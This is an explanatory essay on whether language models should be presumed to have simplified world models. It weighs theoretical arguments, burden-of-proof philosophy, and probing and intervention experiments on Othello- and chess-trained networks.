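# Should language models be presumed to have simplified world models? The evidence and the burden of proof

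## The argument for presuming a world model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. Researchers disagree about how these networks predict text so well. Some think that a network trained on enough text develops a rough picture of the things the text describes, which they call a world model. Others think that it relies only on regularities among the words. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the dispute as still central to the study of language processing.

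People disagree about whether language models have world models, and also about who bears the burden of proof. Some would presume that any capable language model has a simplified and partly wrong world model until someone shows that it doesn't. Others think that whoever claims a language model has a world model should demonstrate it, case by case. Deciding between these positions requires evidence about the networks and a clear idea of what a presumption is.

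### How the networks work, and how researchers look inside

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred, so it is large when the model nearly rules out the token that follows. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

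Early models such as GPT-2 were trained only to predict the next token. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, explains that developers now add further training, typically reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses they consider helpful.

The training task alone does not show what happens inside the network. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares training with natural selection, which shaped humans for reproduction even though they don't think about reproduction when they do sums. The comparison refutes the argument that because a model's job is to predict tokens, it can contain only word frequencies. Alexander also thinks the inside probably does look like a world model, because the best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know about tigers. That claim depends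 on what prediction requires, which the comparison with evolution does not establish.

Finding out whether a language model has a world model means examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates the methods with a story. A boy called Maxi has chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to a green one. The question is where Maxi will look for it.

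Researchers can ask the model directly, but even if it gives the right answer, "the blue cupboard", the puzzle may have appeared in its training text, or the model may be following a superficial cue. They can also train a probe, a small function that reads one chosen fact from the activations, such as where Maxi believes the chocolate to be. A probe that succeeds on new stories shows that the information is there, but a powerful probe can work out the answer itself instead of reading it off, and the network may not use the information the probe finds. To check for an overly powerful probe, researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores, as Kenneth Li describes in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023).

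To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They change the activations partway through a run to encode the belief that the object is in the green cupboard, then check whether the model's answer changes to "green". Van Duijn and colleagues rank this as the strongest kind of evidence for a claim about machine cognition, but find it scarce. Interventions require access to the weights, which limits most of this work to small models and narrow tasks.

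### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model is older than the field of artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and use it to try out options before acting. People now use the term loosely, and Melanie Mitchell collects several definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The most permissive requires only an internal representation that simulates aspects of the external world. Stricter ones also require that the representation have causal structure and be efficient to use. A workable informal definition is an internal state of a network that corresponds to the state of whatever produced its data, and that the network uses. The "world" can be something small, such as a game board,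 a street grid or the situation in a story.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense of "world model". In the weak sense, a network has a world model if one can decode the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent (one consistent model rather than many local fragments), the network must use it causally, and it must support generalisation to new situations. On their reading, the evidence mostly supports world models in the weak sense, and in the strong sense only in domains that the training data cover densely. Models that learn from what people happened to write down end up with something like "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches".

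Many cases fall between the two senses. A network might use a representation, so that interventions on it work, even though the representation fails in situations that the training data rarely covered. Two people may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the network has a world model, because one is judging by the interventions and the other by the failures.

"Simplified" also needs defining, and Mitchell reports a useful scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who sorts models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a look-up table gives stored answers to a fixed set of questions. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork device with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions, but not what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Answering that requires a simulator that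 includes the forces. Among the world models that researchers claim to have found in language models, Mitchell considers the most map-like to be the arrangements of words in space and time that arise simply from which words occur together. She compares a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. On this scale, a simplified world model can be a good map, which is more than a look-up table even though it can't answer the questions an orrery can.

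The argument for presuming a world model does not depend on whether a language model understands anything or is conscious. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for meaning. One can accept this and still ask whether the rule book contains a map of Beijing. Li, in The Gradient, likewise claims that a network can track a game but declines to comment on whether it understands the game. Consciousness is even less relevant. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that capacities such as spatial orientation could in principle exist without it, and that most animals are plausibly sentient although they reason poorly about other minds. In a 2022 poll, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could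 understand language in some non-trivial sense, but the poll did not measure how many of them believed in world models.

### Four rival hypotheses

Four accounts of what lies behind a language model's success are in play.

- Surface statistics only: the network has stored which tokens occur together, in great detail, and represents nothing of what the text is about. The view that these models perform "approximate retrieval" from memorised text belongs here.
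- A patchwork of heuristics: the network has many local rules, each right in some situations, with no single consistent representation behind them.
- A simplified and partly wrong world model: the network has a representation that leaves out or distorts much of its subject but keeps enough structure to guide predictions.
- A coherent world model: the network has one consistent representation that holds up in unfamiliar situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, work out what this would require when the underlying world has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them.

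In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes something close to a coherent world model. He says large networks have a compressed, abstract and usable representation of the world, of people and even of their hopes. Quanta Magazine favours the view that language models have a patchwork instead, and compares it to the parable of the blind men and the elephant. Researchers who look for a coherent world model find separate pieces, as if they had looked for an elephant and found a bit of snake, a chunk of tree and some rope.

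The patchwork and the simplified model are the hardest pair to tell apart, since both allow for many successes and many errors, but the pattern of errors should differ. Suppose a woman's mental map of her city places a bridge two streets north of its real location. Every route she plans across that bridge will go wrong in the same way, and correcting the bridge's position will fix them all. If she had instead memorised a thousand separate sets of directions, her mistakes could be unrelated, and correcting one would leave the others unchanged. A simplified world model should therefore produce related errors, so counting errors without examining how they relate will not distinguish the two hypotheses.

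The answer may also vary by domain within a single model. A model might have a fairly accurate map of European geography but do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics that each work only in a narrow range of cases.

### The argument in six steps

The case for a presumption runs like this:

1. Small networks trained on nothing but sequences have formed world models.
2. Large language models share their architecture and their training objective.
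3. Large language models succeed across a very wide range of domains.
4. Some world model explains this success better than no world model does.
5. So some world model is the default, and a model's errors count against the accuracy of its world model, not against its existence.
6. So whoever denies that a language model has a world model owes the evidence.

The first three steps are empirical. The small networks are mainly ones that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell calls this work perhaps the most widely cited evidence on the question. Large language models are known to share these networks' architecture and training objective, though today's models also receive further training. It is less clear how strongly this resemblance supports the argument. Li notes in The Gradient that an Othello position contains everything in the earlier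 moves that bears on the next one, and the experimenters knew beforehand what such a position looks like. With a real language model, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they would be looking for.

Step 4 is also empirical, but it is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which alternative explanations it considers. "No world model" can mean either surface statistics or a patchwork of heuristics. The step is fairly persuasive against surface statistics, because stored word patterns should do badly on questions that nobody has asked before. But a network with a trillion weights has room for an enormous number of local rules, which together might cover a very wide range of domains. Broad success alone therefore doesn't rule out the patchwork, and step 4 supports a simplified world model only if something else does.

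Step 5 moves the argument from evidence to rules, because setting a default is a decision about how to conduct an inquiry. The second half of the step, on how to count errors, has some merit. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction to machines: a model may fail a test because of the wording of the prompt or the required format of the answer. By the same reasoning, though, passing a single test does not establish a capacity. Applied without limit, the rule would also mean that no error could ever count against the presumption, so it needs an exception for errors that no single mistaken world model could produce, such as directions that imply a bridge in three different places. Step 6 is purely a rule of debate, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

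The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng reviewed most of the empirical evidence in a letter to readers, *Does AI Understand the World?*. He finds the Othello work a compelling demonstration and has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. He points out that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, which he finds very hard to explain otherwise. This is evidence against the view that a network only knows which English words go together, but weaker evidence against a patchwork of local rules, since those rules could operate on something that the languages share. Ng does not say that doubters bear the burden of proof, and he adds that there is no widely agreed scientific test for understanding.

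Nobody can represent the world as exactly as an Othello board, but an imperfect model can still be very useful. People model one another's behaviour far less precisely than they model a chess position, yet their predictions are mostly good enough. If a rough model of a messy subject improves predictions of the next token, training will tend to favour it despite its omissions. It is therefore natural to expect a simplified world model, and errors alone are weak evidence against one. This leaves open whether training would find such a model before it found a collection of heuristics that worked well enough.

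### Three things called "burden of proof"

The claim that the denier "owes the evidence" can mean at least three things: that the denier must speak first, that the denier needs more evidence than the other side, or that everyone should assume a world model in the meantime. In a murder trial, the side that must speak first is not always the side that needs more evidence. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) describes a common-law procedure in which a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, or the court will not consider the plea. The prosecution must then convince the court beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence. The court presumes him innocent throughout, even though he had to raise the issue first.

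Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, separate the duty to provide arguments (the dialectical burden) from the requirement to have enough evidence for one's own view (the attitudinal burden). The duty to provide arguments is often uneven, and reasonably so. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct need not defend the claim, whereas someone who denies it should expect to be asked why. Aijaz and colleagues hold that the evidence requirement should be the same for both sides when the only aim is to find out what is true. It can be uneven when the inquiry serves some further end, such as deciding on an action that would be very risky if a certain proposition were false.

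A presumption settles what to assume in the meantime. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes legal presumptions as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone meets an evidentiary burden. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) defines a presumption as a status of a claim that places the burden of proof on anyone who would reject it. It adds that rebutting a presumption should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. By that standard, a sceptic about language models would not have to prove that no world model exists anywhere in the network.

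Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop from whom most later accounts start, insisted that a presumption in favor of a view means that the view stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably true. This creates a difficulty for step 5, which derives its default from an explanation of the models' success. If the explanation is good, a world model is probable, and one can give the probability without calling it a default. If the explanation is poor, the default must rest on something else, perhaps the consequences of being wrong, and the six steps do not supply it.

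Alfred Sidgwick objected to Whately in 1884 that outside the courts, no one has the authority to set presumptions for ordinary argument. As Godden and Walton report his view, a person who declines to prove an assertion suffers no penalty except that the assertion remains untested and an inquiring audience remains unconvinced.

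## Theory: whether predicting text requires modelling the world

If language models should be presumed to have world models because they probably do, theory could provide some of the reason to think so before anyone examines a network. Several arguments, some of them mathematical, conclude that a system that predicts text well must model what the text is about. The value of each argument depends on how much it assumes about the predictor and whether it rules out a patchwork of heuristics as well as bare surface statistics.

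### The prediction argument

Text has causes that do not appear in it, such as the layout of a city or the beliefs of the writer. A predictor that tracks these causes makes smaller errors than one that ignores them. Training strengthens whatever lowers the error, so it should favour networks that track these causes and therefore have a world model.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) credits a version of this argument to Jacob Andreas. The training text is full of contradictions, but a single document mostly reflects one author's consistent point of view, so a good way to predict the rest of it is to work out what its author believes and intends. The paper illustrates the benefit with the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Someone predicting how a person will continue this list does better to encode it as the primes below 20 than to memorise each number.

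The same example shows where the argument is weak. This list is so common in print that a network could simply memorise it. It could not memorise every list that starts at an arbitrary nine-digit prime, but it could still improve its predictions without working out which numbers are prime. It could learn that the last digit has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that the digits must not add up to a multiple of three. Those two rules eliminate 22 of every 30 whole numbers, so they would lower the prediction error a good deal. Training would reinforce this small patchwork of heuristics because it favours lower error however the network achieves it.

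Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, gives a more careful version. Like Scott Alexander, he compares training with natural selection, but his example is the New York subway. He argues that a robust model of the subway system would help a lot in predicting conversations about it. He concludes that *truly* minimising prediction error would require deep models of the world, and that good enough optimisation over a broad enough range of possible networks ought to produce them. He thought it was an empirical question whether the language models of the time already had such models.

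Real training stops well short of the true minimum, so what a model learns depends heavily on how much each improvement reduces the average penalty. In the story of Maxi's chocolate, a model that has lost track of the chocolate gives "blue" and "green" a probability of one half each and incurs a penalty of about 0.69. A model that has kept track might give the right colour 0.95 and incur about 0.05. The difference is 0.64 on one token, but if such tokens occur once in 100,000, the average reduction per token is only 0.0000064. A habit of grammar that reduces the penalty by 0.1 on one token in fifty lowers the average about three hundred times as much. Training will therefore tend to produce the grammatical habit long before the ability to track the chocolate, which a network with limited capacity may never learn. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, so it can miss a mechanism that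 only helps once it is complete.

If one mechanism can track objects in every story, as well as people and parcels, the improvements it makes to prediction add up across all of those passages. The prediction argument is therefore strongest for general structure that many texts share, and weakest for the details of any one subject.

### The compression argument

Another argument compares the size of a network with the size of its training text. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B, whose 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB. Its training text took up roughly 4 to 15 TB, or 30 to 100 times as much. The network is too small to contain a copy of the text, so it must have compressed the text, and the argument is that the best way to compress descriptions of a world is to model that world.

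Gilestro claims only that this rules out a look-up table covering all the training text. Language models could still memorise particular passages, rare facts or test questions, and they demonstrably do. Compression also does not imply comprehension, since the file-compression program gzip shrinks text by exploiting repetition, without understanding it.

140 GB is also a lot of space, enough for the plain text of more than 200,000 novels. The New York subway has about 470 stations, which makes roughly 220,000 possible trips from one station to another. Written directions for every trip, at 200 characters each, would fill about 44 MB, or 0.03% of the space that the weights occupy. A map would take far less space, but the network has enough room to do without one for the subway. It would run out of room only if it stored a complete list for everything that people write about.

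When space is short, a map is only one way to save it. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, point out that there are many ways to compress a dataset, which lead to different approximations of its regularities. The rule "to get from Brooklyn to the Bronx, go through Manhattan" covers thousands of subway trips, and a few hundred rules like it would replace most of the list of trips without amounting to a map. The compression argument is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't simply store its data, but it does little to show whether the model uses heuristics or a simplified world model.

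### Theorems about regulators and agents

People who think good performance requires a model sometimes cite a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model. But the policy could be to do the same thing in *every* state. A paperweight keeps a page in place whatever the wind does, and nobody would say that it models the wind.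 In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) take inspiration from the idea that a model shares the structure of what it models, but they see little immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved results that come closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision based on partial information. The agent's regret is how far its decision falls short of the best possible one. Suppose someone intervenes in the environment, such as by fixing one variable at a new value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent's regret stays low under a very large set of such interventions, covering all the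 variables in the environment, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which and how strongly. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has no regret, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To keep judging their risks well without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

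This theorem applies to decisions that do not alter the environment, and text prediction fits that description. But the theorem also requires robustness, and nobody has shown that a language model's error would stay low under every change to the world behind its text. Training measures that error only on text people actually wrote. Richens and Everitt expect that a less robust agent would still reveal part of a causal model, but they have not proved it. They also warn that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. If two variables are correlated, the statistics alone usually fit either one causing the other. Language models may have less of this problem than the warning suggests, because people also write about what happened when they changed something, for example by replacing a fuse.

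Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem is about agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, the agent sees the state in full, and it can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals made up of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short: for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

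√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. This is like asking it to flip a weighted coin a hundred times and get either at most *k* heads or more than *k*, whichever it prefers. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the value of *k* at which it switches shows how the coin is weighted. Longer goals require a more accurate model. For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula bounds the error at 0.24 when *n* is 11 and at 0.075 when *n* is 101.

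For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. If *p* is one in a thousand, then with *n* = 101 and the same δ the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that imperfect agents need only sparse world models that cover the more common transitions, which is a fair description of a simplified world model. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

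A language model in its initial training does not fit this description, because its predictions have no effect on the text that comes next. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A next-token predictor resembles such an agent, but it outputs probabilities, whereas the agent in the theorem outputs only a choice of action. If the "environment" is the text itself, those probabilities are the transition probabilities, and any good language model is trivially a model of text. In that case, neither theorem shows whether it also models the city or the cupboard that the text describes.

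Further training narrows the gap, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for completing long tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A model that did nearly as well as possible on a broad range of such tasks would come close to meeting the premises of the 2025 theorem. The requirement that the agent see its whole environment may matter less now, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part.

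Even an agent that met every premise might not have a world model in the sense that matters here, which is an internal state that the network uses. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but say they have not shown that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's internal workings, so it would apply even to a giant table that listed the right action for every situation and goal. Li and colleagues define a world model to exclude such cases. They note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of moves, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game. The theorems limit how ignorant a capable agent can be, but they don't establish whether its knowledge is organised as a single model or as many separate rules.

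### Whether text is enough

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of text can teach a system what language means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give her useful advice.

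Bender and Koller, as Millière and Buckner explain, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate. Language models train on linguistic form alone, so on this definition they have no access to meaning. As with Searle's Chinese Room, one can accept this and still think that the octopus has a model of the islands. The bear example is more of a problem for the prediction argument, because it suggests that a model learned from messages will fail in situations the messages never covered. How badly it fails depends on the messages. If the islanders had spent years discussing levers, rope and wild animals, an octopus that had worked out how sticks behave could have offered some advice. Two people also produce far less text than the trillions of tokens in a modern training set.

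Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make a related objection that doesn't rely on a theory of meaning. They accept that language models represent some facts about entities and space, but argue that the training objective doesn't force these representations to be causally consistent. They add that text is a lossy record of the world. Many different situations could produce the same sentence, and more text may not fully resolve the ambiguity.

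A single sentence is plainly compatible with many situations, but a sequence of sentences can reveal much more than any one of them. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that evolve by fixed rules. Suppose the state of such a system consists of *n* numbers, and an observer records only one number at each moment. Each reading loses most of the information, yet under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion. Text is not a regular series of measurements, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but it does show that a state can be recoverable even when each observation of it is ambiguous. Where text leaves two situations indistinguishable, a predictor of text does not need to tell them apart. The ambiguity is therefore a stronger reason to expect a simplified world model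 than to expect none.

### As much of a model as the tasks demand

Yildirim and Paul describe how simplified the model should be. They distinguish worldly knowledge, which draws on a model that preserves the causal structure of things, from instrumental knowledge, which is the ability to perform tasks. A network can acquire instrumental knowledge by inferring which task a text poses. The abbreviation "TL;DR", for example, signals that a summary comes next. Yildirim and Paul think a system might translate between languages this way with little or no knowledge of the physical world.

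Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A model of how solid objects behave would treat the two questions alike. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 might instead have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common wordings but fails for rarer ones. Two questions to a 2023 system are a small sample, and newer models may well answer both correctly, but the example shows how a network could answer some physics questions correctly without representing any physics.

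Yildirim and Paul argue that world models require a lot of computation, and that a detailed simulation of moving objects may require as much as the language model itself. Most tasks need only a coarse model. For example, predicting whether a spilled drink will run left or right takes much less detail than predicting its exact path. They therefore propose that a language model acquires worldly knowledge through an implicit trade-off between the computation a world model requires and the needs of tasks that are frequent in training. People simplify in a similar way, and seem to plan a route through a maze with a mental map that includes only some of the walls. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

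This account also limits what the board-game experiments can establish. Yildirim and Paul regard them as showing that next-token prediction can recover the process that generated the data. But the network that learned Othello saw more than a million training examples from one small world, in which every square has its own token. Ordinary life is not divided into such discrete units, and nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover it as densely.

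### Whose world the text describes

If training does produce a model of the text's source, the immediate source is people. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this in *Generative Emergent Communication*. Each person forms a model of the world by perceiving and acting in it. People then coordinate through language, which comes to express a model that the whole society shares, and a collection of texts is a sample from that shared model. In their terms, society encodes its experience into language and a language model decodes it. The network has never encountered the world, so it captures the structure of people's ideas about the world.

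Taniguchi and colleagues describe mathematically how a shared language could emerge among agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The further claim that a network must reproduce the structure of human concepts to predict text is a form of the prediction argument and has the same gaps. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct empirical evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

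The proposal affects which errors we should expect. Reno is west of Los Angeles, but many people place it to the east because Nevada is east of California. A network trained only on casual conversation might consistently make the same mistake. A network also trained on atlases could correct it, but it would still need to predict what people who hadn't read atlases would write. Representing both where Reno is and where a given writer thinks it is would therefore help it predict text.

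In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that indicated whether a review was favourable. By fixing the neuron's value, they could make the network write favourable or unfavourable text. Li and colleagues count this as an early example of a network modelling the reviewer's state of mind, though the neuron need not represent anything about the product.

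They also point out that map-like structure of the kind Mitchell described is already in the text, in simple counts of which words occur together, before any network is trained on it. We would expect this if Taniguchi and colleagues are right that the structure is inherited from people, but it makes surface statistics harder to distinguish from a world model than those terms suggest.

### How much theory can license

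Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a *local* world model, which operates only for some kinds of input. The theoretical arguments also support this view. They give strong reason to expect a world model where text on a subject is plentiful, the hidden state affects many tokens, and shortcuts soon fail. Stories are a good candidate because a predictor that loses track of who is in the room will repeatedly get names and pronouns wrong. There is much less reason to expect a model of the path of a spilled drink, which hardly ever affects the next word. The case for a world model can also vary within a subject, since random Othello games leave a network fewer shortcuts than championship games do.

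A network's success at predicting text is reason enough to expect it to have simplified world models of some things. But theory doesn't justify assuming that it has one for a particular disputed domain, unless we also know what the network would have had to learn from the training data in that domain.

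## Experiments on small networks trained on game moves

Board games suit these experiments because a short program can work out what is on every square after any list of moves, and researchers can compare the result with a network's activations. The best-known experiments use Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

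### The original Othello experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square left to play on after four discs fill the centre at the start. The model had 8 layers and about 25 million weights, which started out random. Nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours or that there is a board.

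Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. Random games contain no strategy, so the second copy could learn only which moves are legal. They then gave each copy the beginnings of new games and checked whether the move it assigned the highest probability was legal. It was legal 99.99% of the time for the copy trained on random games, about 95% for the copy trained on championship games, and less than 7% for an untrained copy.

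Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues tested for memorisation anyway. They trained a network on a new set of 20 million games in which Black never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still made an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. The network therefore can't have relied on a table of stored games, but it could have used a collection of local rules, because a rule about a few neighbouring squares works equally well whatever the opening.

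Checking only the most probable move is also a rather lenient test. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but rises towards the end, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, meaning they could only add up the activations with fixed weights. Others were nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks. The table shows the share of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at its best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time.

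| Probe | Network trained on random games | Network trained on championship games | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

The linear probes did little better on a trained network than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better, but Melanie Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this didn't impress her at first, because probes that powerful might have computed the board position themselves from a compressed copy of the move list.

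The intervention results are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations from the fourth layer onwards until the probe classified the disc as black. They left the input list of moves unchanged. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

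In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore made sensible predictions for boards unlike any that arose in its training games, which it could not have done by looking up what usually follows a familiar sequence of moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work after all if they classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) rather than "black" or "white". Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rules in terms of "mine" and "yours" are the same for both, so it doesn't have to learn them twice.

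The original linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and which side is to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour in every case, but a small neural network can combine them, which is probably what the nonlinear probes had been doing.

The finding resolves Mitchell's original doubt. A linear probe is much too simple to replay a game and work out which discs have changed colour, so the network must have done so itself. The finding also makes the edits simpler, because each statement about a square, such as "D4 is mine", corresponds to a fixed direction in the activations. Adding a multiple of that direction changes the network's record of the square. Nanda and colleagues used this method to reduce the average number of errors from 2.72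 to 0.10, about the same result as Li's more elaborate procedure. When they erased a disc instead of changing its owner, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these claims and failed, and she now says she is quite impressed.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one disc at a time, the network's predictions shifted towards those for a board where that disc had not been flipped. This information seems to be part of how the network keeps its representation of the board up to date.

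None of this seems to require a large network or one particular design. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that other researchers found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer network, although it becomes more accurate with depth. Researchers have also matched the features that several other language models learn from Othello moves to positions on the board, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples for the matching.

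### Chess, from games that people played

Random games are an odd kind of training data, and the network trained on championship games gave worse results. Nanda and colleagues also had little success applying their methods to it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship collection was too small. Chess is much more popular than Othello, so he could train on 16 million games people had played online.

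His networks read the games as ordinary text, one character at a time, in the standard notation that begins "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying memorized games.

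A chess square can be in 13 states: empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes identified the correct state 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then deleted a piece the network was about to move from its internal board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves without the deletion were moves of the missing piece. The edits were less precise than in Othello, because erasing one pawn also made the network's record of the others less clear.

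Karvonen found that the network also estimates how good the players are. A linear probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. The text doesn't include ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next one. The network also uses this estimate when it plays. When a game began with 20 random moves, it scored only 16.7% against Stockfish, apparently because it continued the game as a weak player would. When Karvonen added the direction for high skill to its activations, the score rose to 43.2%.

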